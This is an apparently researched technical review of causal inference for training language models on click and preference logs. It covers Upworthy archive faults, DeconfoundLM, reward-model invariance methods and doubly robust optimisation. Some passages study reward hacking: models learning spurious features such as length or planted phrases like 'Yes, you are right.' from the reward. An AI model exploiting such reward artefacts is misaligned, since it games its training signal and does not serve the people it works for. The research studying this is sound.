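At the end of 2013, according to Matias and colleagues, people were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world, so its audience was probably changing quickly. The randomisation of the archive's tests also seems to have failed around that time. *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reports probable faults in the 7,004 tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, which are 22% of the total. It asks researchers to treat these tests as not randomised and to leave them out of causal analyses.

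According to a post on the archive's website (Matias, 2024), a scholar noticed that in some tests one headline had far more viewers than another, which random assignment with equal chances should not produce. The archive's creators checked the code and consulted Upworthy's former engineers. Their best guess is a fault in the cache, an outside service that stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's software chose headlines at random, but the cache would have stored a page with one headline and shown it to everybody until the copy expired, then done the same with the next headline. Nobody can confirm this because the cache settings are lost, but the imbalance varied with the hour of publication, as it would with such a fault.

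A fault like this brings confounding back into an experiment. If everyone between two and three o'clock sees headline A and everyone between three and four sees headline B, the difference in clicks reflects the hour as well as the wording. Visitors who arrive together may also resemble each other, perhaps because they followed the same shared link. An ordinary significance test treats them as independent, so it will find too many significant differences. Faulty experiments could therefore be over-represented among the 41,624 pairs that Loghmani treats as true preferences.

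Loghmani's paper appeared in May 2025, after the correction. It starts from all 32,487 tests and does not mention leaving any out. But Jung and An removed the affected period before their analysis, and so did *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which uses the archive to check simulated readers against real ones. The Upworthy Research Archive now has a column that flags the tests at risk, so they are easy to exclude.

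The fault is unlikely to have caused the gap between 0.82 and 0.74, because wrong labels in the test pairs pull every model's AUC towards 0.5. Suppose that 22% of the test pairs came from faulty tests, and that a quarter of those named the wrong winner, with errors unrelated to the wording. The AUCs on correct labels would then be about 0.86 and 0.77, a slightly larger gap than reported. Wrong labels in the training pairs would also put the experimental arm at a disadvantage, since its advantage depends on proper randomisation.

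Matias and colleagues asked the teams that had published causal research based on the archive to repeat their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of the findings changed materially. One team had studied pronouns and other linguistic features in 24,333 pairs of headlines, and another had studied negative words in 22,743 tests. Both got nearly identical results the second time.

Loghmani's results on monthly patterns are more vulnerable to the faulty tests, which are concentrated in less than seven months. The studies whose results held up estimated averages over thousands of tests from the whole period. If the cache also affected how the site counted viewers or clicks, it could have changed the monthly averages. Loghmani would need to repeat the monthly analysis without the flagged tests to rule this out.

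### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on a current large model. SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, is tiny by present standards, and Pythia dates from 2023. Loghmani's revision, which a NeurIPS workshop accepted in 2025, mentions real datasets in its abstract but gives figures only for simulations.

Jung and An come closest to measuring how much a modern model would lose if it had only a log of past clicks. They cite Loghmani's warning about confounded records and test recent models on the same headlines. Without further training, Qwen3-8B picked the winner in 53.7% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger commercial model, did so in 72.1%. Training on clicks raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 86.5%. But those clicks came from randomised tests, and Jung and An did not train a second model on headlines without their rivals. Their study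 confirms that experimental clicks are a rich source of information about headlines, but it does not measure the loss from using only a log.

Jung and An also trained Qwen3-8B on observational records from other sites. For short videos on a Chinese platform, it learned to predict from a video's title and category whether its ratio of likes to views was high or low. It was right for 71.8% of videos. A rule that used only title length was right for 68.6%, and the difference was within the margin of error. Most of the model's success on that sample could therefore come from title length, and nobody knows whether title length affects likes or merely varies with the kind of video. When Jung and An trained a new model on videos with matched title lengths, it beat the length rule by 15.3 points, so titles contain other useful information. The records cannot show whether that information is causal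 either, because the platform's algorithm decided who saw each video.

Other recent work builds on observational text without testing for the error. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) sort past texts into a few styles and learn from the log which style suits which situation. To produce a text, they sample from the existing system until it generates one in the chosen style. This deals with poor overlap, since each style occurs more often than any single text. But the method assumes no unmeasured confounding. In Loghmani's first experiment, that assumption would fail for any developer who had not recorded the day of the week.

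The experiments need little compute, so that does not explain why they haven't been repeated. Loghmani's DPO stage took about an hour per training run on a single graphics card, and the longest computation for the Upworthy models took an hour and a half. A larger model would need more compute, but running the Monday experiment with random markers, or the Upworthy experiment with equal amounts of data in both arms, would still be a small project.

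## Simulated headlines and the removal of a known confounder

A record of clicks cannot show how an article would have done under a headline it never had, so a developer who corrects the record for a confounder has no true effect to check the correction against. In the tests on forum votes and headline clicks, even the role of the posting date remained uncertain. Loghmani therefore tested a correction on simulated outcomes. The simulation uses real headlines, but a formula sets how well each one does, so the true effect of the wording is known exactly.

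### The simulated news site

The headlines come from MIND, a Microsoft collection of about 160,000 English news articles, of which Loghmani used the 54,553 about sport. An existing classifier gives each headline a sentiment score $s$, which is higher for more positive wording and stands in for quality. The outcome is

$$y = s + 0.1\,p + \nu,$$

where $p$ is the popularity of the topic and $\nu$ is random noise. Popularity depends partly on a team score $R$, which is 1 if the headline names a West Coast team, 2 for a Central team, 3 for an East Coast team and 0 if it names none. (The points add up if it names several.) Loghmani computed popularity in two ways, with a second noise term $\varepsilon$:

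- *Orthogonal case*: $p = R + \varepsilon$. Readers care most about East Coast teams, and popularity has no built-in link to sentiment.
- *Entangled case*: $p = R - 10.5\,s + \varepsilon$. Gloomy headlines also go with popular topics, as when a sad event draws a crowd.

### How DeconfoundLM works

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the recorded outcome is a sum:

$$y = g(T, F) + h(C) + \text{noise}.$$

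Here $T$ is the text, $F$ stands for other recorded features that matter, such as the content of the article, and $C$ for the recorded confounders. The developer then takes four steps:

1. Estimate $h$, the part of the outcome that the confounders produce.
2. Subtract that estimate from every recorded outcome.
3. Train the reward model to predict the remainder.
4. Optimise the language model against this reward model in the usual way.

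For a rental site, $h$ might be a fixed number of bookings lost for each extra dollar of price. In the simulation, $h$ is $0.1p$, so removing a perfect estimate of it would leave $s + \nu$, the true quality plus noise.

The first step is difficult when the confounder and the text are related. Suppose sentiment has a standard deviation of 0.3, $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, and headlines name teams about as often as Loghmani's fine-tuned model does. In the entangled case, a plain regression of the outcome on popularity gives a coefficient of about 0.02 instead of 0.1, because most popular headlines are negative in sentiment, which offsets most of popularity's effect on the outcome.

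An instrumental variable, like those in the forum study by Dev and colleagues, can get around this. It has to change popularity and affect the outcome only through popularity, and it must not share a cause with the outcome. For an instrument $Z$ that is either 0 or 1, the effect is a ratio of two differences, which Oprescu, in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects by Combining Weak Instruments and Observational Data*, states for people with given characteristics. Without the characteristics, it is

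$$\text{effect of } p = \frac{E[y \mid Z=1] - E[y \mid Z=0]}{E[p \mid Z=1] - E[p \mid Z=0]}.$$

In the simulation, a team name could serve as the instrument. Suppose headlines that name an East Coast team and headlines that name no team both have an average sentiment of 0.45. In the entangled case, their average popularity is −1.725 and −4.725, respectively, and their average outcome is 0.2775 and −0.0225. Dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in popularity gives 0.3/3 = 0.1, which is correct even though sentiment and popularity are strongly related.

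It is unclear whether Loghmani used team names as the instrument. The first version of the paper mentions "an instrumental variable strategy" but does not identify the instrument, and neither does the abstract of the later workshop version. Loghmani refers readers to a project page for the code. The choice of instrument matters because team names may share a cause with the outcome, such as the kind of story. When Loghmani trained a model on sentiment alone, its mentions of teams fell by a third, which suggests that headlines with team names tend to be less positive.

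### What the trained models wrote

Loghmani fine-tuned SmolLM2, the same small model as in the forum experiment, on 20,000 articles using SFT, trained reward models on another 10,000, and then optimised the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each version wrote headlines for 3,000 new articles. The table gives the headlines' average sentiment and the number that named West Coast, Central and East Coast teams. For the versions trained with a reward, these figures are averages over five runs.

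| Reward used in training | Sentiment, orthogonal | Teams named (W / C / E) | Sentiment, entangled | Teams named (W / C / E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.476 | 147 / 579 / 613 | 0.476 | 147 / 579 / 613 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 121 / 395 / 466 | 0.881 | 121 / 395 / 466 |
| Raw outcome | 0.727 | 186 / 809 / 1,190 | 0.493 | 125 / 493 / 1,119 |
| Raw outcome, popularity added to the prompt | 0.802 | 148 / 509 / 544 | 0.494 | 194 / 756 / 845 |
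| Raw outcome, popularity added to the final layer | 0.822 | 128 / 440 / 499 | 0.521 | 192 / 718 / 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 138 / 471 / 531 | 0.850 | 126 / 433 / 490 |

In the orthogonal case, the model trained on the raw outcome learned both a true pattern and a spurious one. Its headlines became much more positive, and almost twice as many of them named an East Coast team. DeconfoundLM did better on both counts. Loghmani reports no statistically significant difference in sentiment between DeconfoundLM and training on the noisy true reward, though a small difference could easily go undetected in five runs. Giving the reward model the popularity figure, a simpler method, also improved on the raw outcome. The final-layer version of this method came within 0.02 of DeconfoundLM on sentiment, well inside the margin of error, and named teams slightly less often.

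The case for DeconfoundLM therefore depends on the entangled simulation. In that simulation, training on the raw outcome barely improved sentiment, and giving the reward model the popularity figure helped little, while DeconfoundLM reached a sentiment of 0.850. Training on the raw outcome produced an average of 1,119 East Coast headlines with a standard error of 421, which implies that individual runs differed by many hundreds of headlines. That average is too uncertain to confirm a large increase over SFT, although it appears much higher.

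### Why the signal vanishes

Putting the entangled formula for popularity into the formula for the outcome gives

$$y = s + 0.1\,(R - 10.5\,s + \varepsilon) + \nu = -0.05\,s + 0.1R + 0.1\varepsilon + \nu.$$

Sentiment directly raises the outcome by 1 but goes with a loss of 1.05 through popularity, so its strong positive effect appears in the record as a slight negative one. If sentiment scores run from 0 to 1, going from the gloomiest headline to the most cheerful goes with a drop of 0.05 in the outcome, while naming an East Coast team goes with a gain of 0.3. Training a model on the raw outcome therefore encourages it to mention teams rather than write better headlines.

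Loghmani's choice of 10.5 is close to the worst possible. A coefficient of −5 would leave half of the sentiment signal, and −10 would cancel it exactly. Real confounders will usually hide only part of the true effect.

The same algebra shows how accurate the correction has to be. If a developer estimates popularity's effect as $\hat\alpha$ and subtracts $\hat\alpha p$, the remainder is

$$\big(1 - 10.5\,(0.1-\hat\alpha)\big)\,s + (0.1-\hat\alpha)(R+\varepsilon) + \nu.$$

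An estimate of 0.08 would leave sentiment with a coefficient of 0.79, so a slightly flawed instrument would still provide most of the correction. The plain regression's estimate of 0.02 would leave sentiment with a coefficient of only about 0.15.

### Why popularity as an input did not help

At a fixed level of popularity, the outcome is sentiment plus a constant plus noise. A reward model that receives popularity as an input should therefore give sentiment a coefficient of 1. Yet in the entangled case, language models trained with such a reward model hardly improved.

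One possible explanation is that Loghmani recomputed popularity for each new headline. Naming a team raises popularity, so even a perfect reward model would then have rewarded team names. But this would also have been true in the orthogonal case, where the models given the popularity figure named fewer teams than the SFT model.

A more likely explanation is that the reward model cannot estimate sentiment exactly from the text. When Loghmani trained one on sentiment itself, its predictions had a correlation of 0.845 with the true scores on held-out headlines. If sentiment has a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical error is 0.16. After subtracting the team score, popularity equals −10.5 times sentiment plus noise of about 0.5, so it gives a much more precise estimate, with a typical error of about 0.05. Least squares therefore relies on popularity, with the sign reversed, to measure sentiment.

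Let $u$ be the error in reading sentiment from the text, and assume that it is unrelated to everything else. The best prediction then gives the text's sentiment a weight of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + 10.5^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 2.83} \approx 0.08,$$

instead of 1. It also gives an East Coast team name a bonus of about 0.26 at fixed popularity. If a headline names a popular team and is no more popular than the rest, something must be holding its popularity down, and in this simulation that is positive sentiment. In the orthogonal case popularity reveals nothing about sentiment, so the weight stays at 1 and the bonus is zero. This pattern fits the table, where the models with popularity as an input succeeded in the orthogonal case and named more teams in the entangled one.

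DeconfoundLM avoids the problem by removing the effect of popularity first. The reward model is not given the popularity figure, so it cannot rely on that figure instead of the headline.

Loghmani also reports each reward's correlation with sentiment on held-out headlines in the entangled case. It was 0.80 for DeconfoundLM, −0.31 for the model given popularity in the prompt, and −0.36 for the model given popularity in the final layer. The two negative figures make those models look worse than they were, because the net coefficient is −0.05 and even a perfect prediction of the outcome would correlate slightly negatively with sentiment. The headlines the language models wrote are better evidence of the failure.

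### Is popularity a confounder here?

Loghmani describes popularity as fans' interest in a team, which would exist whatever the headline said. But the formula computes popularity from the headline. Under a literal reading of the formula, adding a team's name to the headline makes the article more popular, which brings more clicks. Popularity would then be a mediator, a step on the causal path from headline to outcome, and subtracting it would remove part of the headline's effect.

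The two readings rank the models differently. If popularity is a mediator, the formula gives the average outcome that each model's own headlines would earn in the entangled case:

| Model | Sentiment alone | Outcome with popularity recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.476 | 0.081 |
| Raw outcome | 0.493 | 0.124 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.850 | 0.040 |

On this reading, DeconfoundLM produced the least successful headlines of the three. In the orthogonal case the choice matters less, because DeconfoundLM's headlines would score 0.931 and those from the model trained on the raw outcome would score 0.906.

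Popularity is a confounder only if something outside the headline determines it, most naturally the subject of the article. Stanford AI Lab's *Making Causal Inferences with Text* gives a similar example from crowdfunding, where an appeal for someone's medical bills uses different language from an appeal to build wells, and what the money is for also affects how much people give. A sports editor cannot turn a story about a minor team into one about a famous team by changing the headline. If Loghmani had computed popularity from the body of the article, the simulation would have matched this account, and subtracting popularity would clearly have been right.

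*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* studies cases in which all the confounding is in the text, so the confounders of one feature are the text's other features. In such cases, a researcher who wants the effect of sentiment alone should remove the contribution of the team names, even if those names really do attract readers, whereas a developer who wants clicks should keep it.

Before subtracting a variable's effect from real records, a developer can ask whether changing only the text would change that variable. A new title would not change the price of a house, so the effect of price is safe to subtract. But a better title may bring more clicks and so raise the listing's position in the search results. Subtracting the effect of position would then remove part of the title's effect too.

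### Rewards that ignore a feature

Other methods make the reward insensitive to a feature instead of estimating what the feature contributes. Loghmani writes their shared assumption as

$$f(F, C) = f(F),$$

meaning that the true reward depends on the meaningful features $F$ and not at all on $C$. Answer length is the usual example of $C$.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two output heads on the same embedding. The sum of the two scores, $r^Q + r^L$, has to predict which answer people preferred. An added term,

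$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $\rho$ is correlation and $L$ is length, pushes the part of the score related to length into $r^L$. Another penalty keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. The developer then discards $r^L$ and optimises the language model against $r^Q$ alone.

In a test on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations rated by volunteers, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But much of the preference for long answers remained within pairs. Where people had preferred the shorter answer, the new reward model matched their choice 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% but still worse than guessing. It matched their choice in 82.4% of the other pairs, so it chose the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% before and 66% for the human judges. The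 penalty acts on correlation across answers to many different prompts, which can disappear while a preference between two answers to the same prompt remains.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from a stricter condition called counterfactual invariance. If $T(z)$ is the text as it would have been with length $z$, the reward must satisfy $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$ for every pair of lengths $z$ and $z'$. Nobody can observe these counterfactual texts, so they enforce a weaker condition that counterfactual invariance implies. They sort the answers into bins by length and penalise differences in the reward distribution between bins. The method also works for other features that the developer can label.

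To test the penalty, Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. After ordinary training, the model included the sentence in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and to 19.8% when they applied it separately to preferred and rejected answers. The users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the test measures the spread of a stock phrase more than dishonest flattery.

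Forced invariance can also remove useful information. In a test on film reviews, Wang and colleagues made every positive review in the training data mention a concept, such as music. The separate penalties reduced the resulting bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. On restaurant reviews, the same method reduced bias and raised accuracy.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that both methods need the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the embedding into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part without the developer specifying what belongs in each. The reward head uses only the causal part. A second head is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the embedding is trained to make those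 predictions fail. In one test, they planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, while CausalRM lost 1.7.

That result is encouraging for phrases, but there is no reason in the training objective to expect the same for a confounded record. Under this objective, information counts as causal if it helps to predict the label. On the rental site, "affordable" predicts bookings very well, so training would tend to move it into the causal part.

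### When invariance suits the problem

The assumption $f(F, C) = f(F)$ is reasonable for a feature that the developer has decided should not count, such as padding or a stock greeting. It does not hold for prices, seasons or audiences, which affect bookings and clicks. On the invented rental site, suppose the reward depends only on whether a title contains "affordable", and the developer requires the reward to have the same distribution for cheap and luxury houses. Since 80% of titles for cheap houses and 10% of titles for luxury houses contain the word, the reward can meet this requirement only by giving titles with and without the word the same score. This removes the false gain of 13.9 points along with the true loss of one point.

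The loss would be much greater in the entangled simulation, where sentiment and popularity are closely related, because a reward unrelated to popularity also loses most of the sentiment signal. According to the abstract of the later version of Loghmani's paper, DeconfoundLM's objective score was over 16% higher than those of ODIN and other baselines under entangled confounding. In the first version, which did not test ODIN, DeconfoundLM's sentiment was 63% higher than that of the best rival trained on the recorded outcome. Either the new baselines were considerably stronger, or the simulation or its score had changed.

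### Hidden confounders and interactions

The simulation favoured DeconfoundLM because the simulated outcomes have exactly the form the method assumes. Popularity is recorded for every headline, and its effect is added to that of sentiment. Real data may violate either condition.

DeconfoundLM subtracts only recorded confounders. Loghmani assumes that the remaining noise averages zero at any values of the recorded variables, but concedes that selection or a misspecified model can violate this assumption. For human preferences, the missing variables may be impossible to record fully. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists emotions, social norms and cultural context among the hidden factors in preference data that no text prompt can fully capture.

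*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, presented at ICML in 2026, addresses hidden confounders. In its example, a model treats "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review and fails once reviews from that source turn negative. The method is designed to separate stable features from ones that change with the source, under assumptions about how the hidden variable acts. It is meant to keep predictions accurate after such a change. The paper does not address what a language model would write if a developer optimised it against those predictions.

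Additive effects are also a strong assumption. On the invented rental site, a cheap house has a booking rate 20 points higher than a luxury one when neither title contains "affordable", and 22 points higher when both do, so no single number for the effect of price is correct. Subtracting 20 points from the cheap houses' rates makes the word appear to lower bookings by 0.2 points, and subtracting 22 makes it appear to lower them by 1.6. On average, it actually lowers them by 1 point. Both results have the right sign, but a model trained on either would not learn that the word is harmless for a cheap house and harmful for a luxury one. Loghmani is working on a more general version that relaxes these assumptions.

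A developer with even a small randomised dataset does not need a complete list of confounders, because the doubly robust method of Lin and colleagues stays unbiased even when its outcome model is fitted to confounded records.

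## Combining randomised data with past records

The basic method of Lin and colleagues, causal preference optimisation (CPO), uses only randomised data. The experiment records how readers responded to its own mix of texts. A newly trained model writes some of those texts more often and others less, so its average outcome would differ from the experiment's. CPO reweights the experiment's outcomes to estimate the model's average, then trains the model to raise it.

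### Importance weighting

Let $P^R(x)$ be the probability that the experiment showed text $x$, and $P^f(x)$ the probability that the model $f$ writes it. With $g(x)$ as before, the average outcome if everyone had read $x$, the developer wants to maximise

$$V(f) = \sum_x P^f(x)\,g(x) = \sum_x P^R(x)\,\frac{P^f(x)}{P^R(x)}\,g(x).$$

The second step multiplies and divides by the same number, which turns the sum into an average over the experiment's own texts. Since chance decided who read what, readers of $x$ respond with $g(x)$ on average, and the developer can estimate $V(f)$ by giving each of the $n$ recorded responses the weight of its text, $w(x) = P^f(x)/P^R(x)$, and averaging:

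$$\hat V(f) = \frac{w(X_1)\,Y_1 + \dots + w(X_n)\,Y_n}{n}.$$

This is importance weighting. (Survey statisticians use the same device to make up for people who do not respond.)

Suppose that the invented rental site puts "affordable" in a random half of its 1,000 titles, and treat all titles with the word as one text and all those without it as another. The 500 listings with the word bring 95 bookings and the other 500 bring 100. The model trained on the confounded log at β = 0.05 used the word 93% of the time, so the weights are 0.93/0.5 = 1.86 and 0.07/0.5 = 0.14. The estimated booking rate is

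$$\frac{1.86\times 95 + 0.14\times 100}{1000} = 19.07\%.$$

That is the model's true rate, whereas the confounded reward model predicted 26.6%. For a model that uses the word 40% of the time, the estimate from the same data is 19.6%, so training on this estimate would make the model use the word less.

### Why the estimate fails far from the data

The weights average one, but a few can be very large. If the experiment had put the word in only 1% of titles, those ten titles would each have a weight of 93, and a single extra booking among them would raise the estimate by 9.3 percentage points. The average squared weight, $\sum_x P^f(x)^2/P^R(x)$, measures how uneven the weights are. It is 1.74 when the experiment splits titles evenly and 86.5 when only 1% have the word. Dividing 1,000 by these figures gives the size of a roughly equally informative unweighted sample, which is 575 listings for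 the even split and 12 for the 1% split.

Weights are much more extreme for whole texts than for single words, because a text's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. If a new model makes every word of a 100-word text 10% more likely, the text's weight is nearly 14,000. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the ratio between a model's probabilities before and after it received feedback on its answers to competition mathematics problems. The logarithm of the ratio averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, which corresponds to a weight of about $10^{62}$. The paper concludes that weighting whole answers is infeasible.

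*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, importance sampling needs a sample of about $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the one that produced the data. A divergence of 5 requires about 150 responses, 10 requires 22,000 and 20 requires nearly 500 million. A KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model, therefore also limits the number of responses needed, provided that the starting model writes texts like those in the experiment.

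The failure is also easy to miss, because a sample that is too small probably contains none of the texts with the largest weights, and the estimated variance can then be misleadingly low. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against relying on this estimate. A partial check is whether the weights in the sample average roughly one, since the average will usually be lower if the sample is far too small.

A developer can also accept some bias in exchange for smaller weights. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) computes weights for groups of similar sentences instead of individual sentences.

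### Adding a reward model

The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a reward model $\hat g$, which the developer can train on plentiful confounded records. It predicts outcomes for $m$ texts $\tilde X_j$ that some fixed language model $f^0$ has written, and the randomised data correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{DR}(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{P^f(X_i)}{\hat P^R(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat g(X_i)\big) + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{P^f(\tilde X_j)}{P^{f^0}(\tilde X_j)}\,\hat g(\tilde X_j).$$

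The hat on $\hat P^R$ allows for the possibility that the developer has the experiment's probabilities wrong.

On the rental site, the confounded reward model predicts 27.6% for titles with the word and 13.6% for titles without it. Weighted by how often the new model writes each kind of title, these predictions average 26.6%. Compared with the experiment's results, they are 8.6 points too high for titles with the word and 6.4 points too low for titles without it. The same weighting gives a correction of −7.5 points, so the estimate is again 19.1%.

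To see why one correct part is enough, take the expected value of both sums and subtract $V(f)$. What remains is the bias:

$$\sum_x P^f(x)\left(\frac{P^R(x)}{\hat P^R(x)} - 1\right)\big(g(x)-\hat g(x)\big).$$

For every text, the first bracket is zero if the probabilities are right, and the second is zero if the reward model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small numbers.

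When the recorded share and the reward model are both badly wrong, the product of their errors can be larger than either error. Suppose the experiment used the word in half of the titles, but the developer's records give a different share. The confounded reward model alone still predicts 26.6%, while the true rate is 19.1%.

| Share of titles with the word, according to the developer | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
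|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| 60% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 89.1% | −13.0% |

The doubly robust estimate is the best of the three with the small mistake, but with the large one it gives a negative booking rate, and the developer would have done better to use the confounded reward model without correcting it.

Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, showed that this can happen even with models that look sound. They simulated a population with an average outcome of 210, hid about half of the outcomes, and gave the analyst distorted versions of the relevant variables. Both of the analyst's models were wrong, but their predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and the usual diagnostic checks showed little sign of a problem. In samples of 1,000, the root-mean-square error was 1.7 for the outcome model alone, 12.1 for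 weighting alone and 157 for a standard doubly robust estimate. A few huge weights account for the largest doubly robust errors, but even the median error was 5.3, against 1.2 for the outcome model. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, using two wrong models is no better than using one.

Lin and colleagues respond that in a randomised experiment the developer knows $P^R$, so one part is always right. For example, if each reader receives one of $n$ texts with equal chances, each text has probability $1/n$. But a language model can also write other texts, which have probability zero in the experiment, so the overlap condition fails. In their own experiments, they estimated $P^R$ with a language model fine-tuned on the experiment's texts, which also gives some probability to unseen texts. They did this for a different reason, which is that a text's frequency in a sample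 differs by chance from its theoretical probability. Random assignment still keeps readers' circumstances from biasing the responses, but the guarantee for the weights now depends on how well the fine-tuned model describes the distribution the texts came from.

### The experiments on Llama 2

Lin and colleagues tested both methods in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023 that is small and old by current standards. They used two randomised datasets. The first contains comments from Reddit and Gab, a site some users move to after being banned elsewhere, with annotators' judgements of whether each comment is hate speech. The aim was to write less hateful text. The second contains short texts about the Hong Kong democracy protests of 2019–2020, which researchers assembled from randomly chosen passages on themes such as bravery or mistreatment. Readers then rated from 0 to 100 how much the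 United States should support Hong Kong. For this dataset, the aim was to write more persuasive text.

All versions of the model began with plain fine-tuning on the texts, and one baseline stopped there. Another baseline then optimised only the reward model's predictions, which form the second sum in the DR-CPO formula. This is a weaker form of ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model, because the drafts come from the fixed pre-trained Llama rather than the model being trained.

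GPT-4 compared 2,000 pairs of completions for each contest. The 95% intervals extend about 2.2 points either way, so a win rate outside 47.8–52.2% differs significantly from 50%.

| Contest | Hate speech: win rate of the method named first | Hong Kong: win rate of the method named first |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| CPO against reward model alone | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning | 52.4% | 47.7% |
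| DR-CPO against reward model alone | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1% |

CPO beat the reward model alone on both datasets. DR-CPO did well on the hate speech data, but on the Hong Kong data it did worse than CPO and slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suspect that the Hong Kong ratings were too hard to predict. Language models predicted them so poorly that the team used a linear regression on word categories instead. Their variance formula supports this explanation. A reward model reduces the variance only if it predicts the differences between texts reasonably well and $m$ is much larger than $n$, and it cannot remove the noise that arises because readers react differently to the same text.

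All the effects are small, which Lin and colleagues expected because they updated only a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. Using GPT-4 as the judge adds more uncertainty. They checked it against 30 people who gave 600 judgements on 200 Hong Kong pairs. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.170 between people and 0.219 between people and GPT-4. If both answers are equally common, a κ of 0.17 means two people agree 58.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues call GPT-4 a reasonable surrogate because it agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, which is a weak standard. Random errors in judging would only pull win rates towards 50%, so the true differences could be larger than the table suggests. A systematic bias in GPT-4's judgements, perhaps towards fluent prose, would be a more serious problem, and 200 pairs with so little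 agreement could hardly reveal it. The check did not cover hate speech.

The doubly robust estimate, a separate measure that doesn't depend on GPT-4, is the best available estimate of the goal. On the Hong Kong data, optimising the reward model alone raised that model's own average prediction from 24.8 to 25.0 but lowered the doubly robust estimate of the same quantity from 24.5 to 22.3. This was before anyone had corrupted the data, so the cause was a poor reward model and not confounding.

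### Negating every outcome

To imitate confounding, Lin and colleagues multiplied all the Hong Kong ratings by −1, so that a 60 became −60, and trained the reward model on the result. The randomised part of DR-CPO kept the true ratings. For each method, GPT-4 compared 600 pairs of texts, one from a version with the true reward model and one from a version with the negated reward model. CPO has no reward model, so its row shows a comparison of two separate training runs on the same data.

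| Method | Win rate of the uncorrupted version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 54.6% | 50.6–58.6% |
| DR-CPO | 45.6% | 41.6–49.6% |
| CPO | 50.5% | 46.5–54.5% |

The method that relied only on the reward model became significantly worse, while DR-CPO became significantly better. Lin and colleagues leave explaining DR-CPO's improvement to future work.

The theory gives no reason to expect an improvement. DR-CPO with a negated reward model is still unbiased if the probabilities are right, but the reward model's errors are about twice the size of the outcomes, so the estimate should be noisier than CPO's. The improvement may be due to chance, but then there is little reason to trust the deterioration either, because the two significant results are almost equally far from 50%. The intervals also reflect only the sample of prompts, and another training run might give a different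 result.

The formula suggests another explanation. A linear regression on negated ratings gives exactly the negated predictions, so the corrupted DR-CPO maximised

$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{P^f(X_i)}{\hat P^R(X_i)}\big(Y_i+\hat g(X_i)\big) - \frac1m\sum_j \frac{P^f(\tilde X_j)}{P^{f^0}(\tilde X_j)}\,\hat g(\tilde X_j).$$

Where $\hat g$ is close to $Y$, the first sum counts the randomised texts about twice as heavily as CPO does, and the second steers the model away from the pre-trained Llama's own drafts. CPO had already beaten DR-CPO on this dataset using the randomised texts alone, so weighting them more heavily may have helped. Doubling the first sum without negating anything would be a simple test of this.

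Negation is also a strange stand-in for confounding. In a rental site's confounded log, the effect of "affordable" is overstated, but the effects of most other words may be accurate, and the developer cannot tell which are wrong. Negation is harsher because it reverses every effect at once, but it is also much easier to detect, since a few dozen randomised ratings would expose it. The reward-only method was training towards the exact opposite of its original objective, so a loss of 54.6 to 45.4 is surprisingly mild and suggests that the original reward model contained little information about persuasion.

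The experiment also does not test the main advantage of DR-CPO, its ability to learn from a large log. The negated dataset contained the same texts as the randomised one, so the reward model had no additional readers or texts to learn from.

### Extensions to pairs and prompts

Lin and colleagues suggested extending the method to pairs of better and worse texts, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) did in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their method combines a model of people's preferences with an estimate of how likely the original language model was to write each response. In their bounds, the loss from errors in these two parts depends on the product of the errors. The corresponding bound for PPO grows in proportion to the error in the reward, and the one for DPO grows in proportion to the error in the original model's probabilities.

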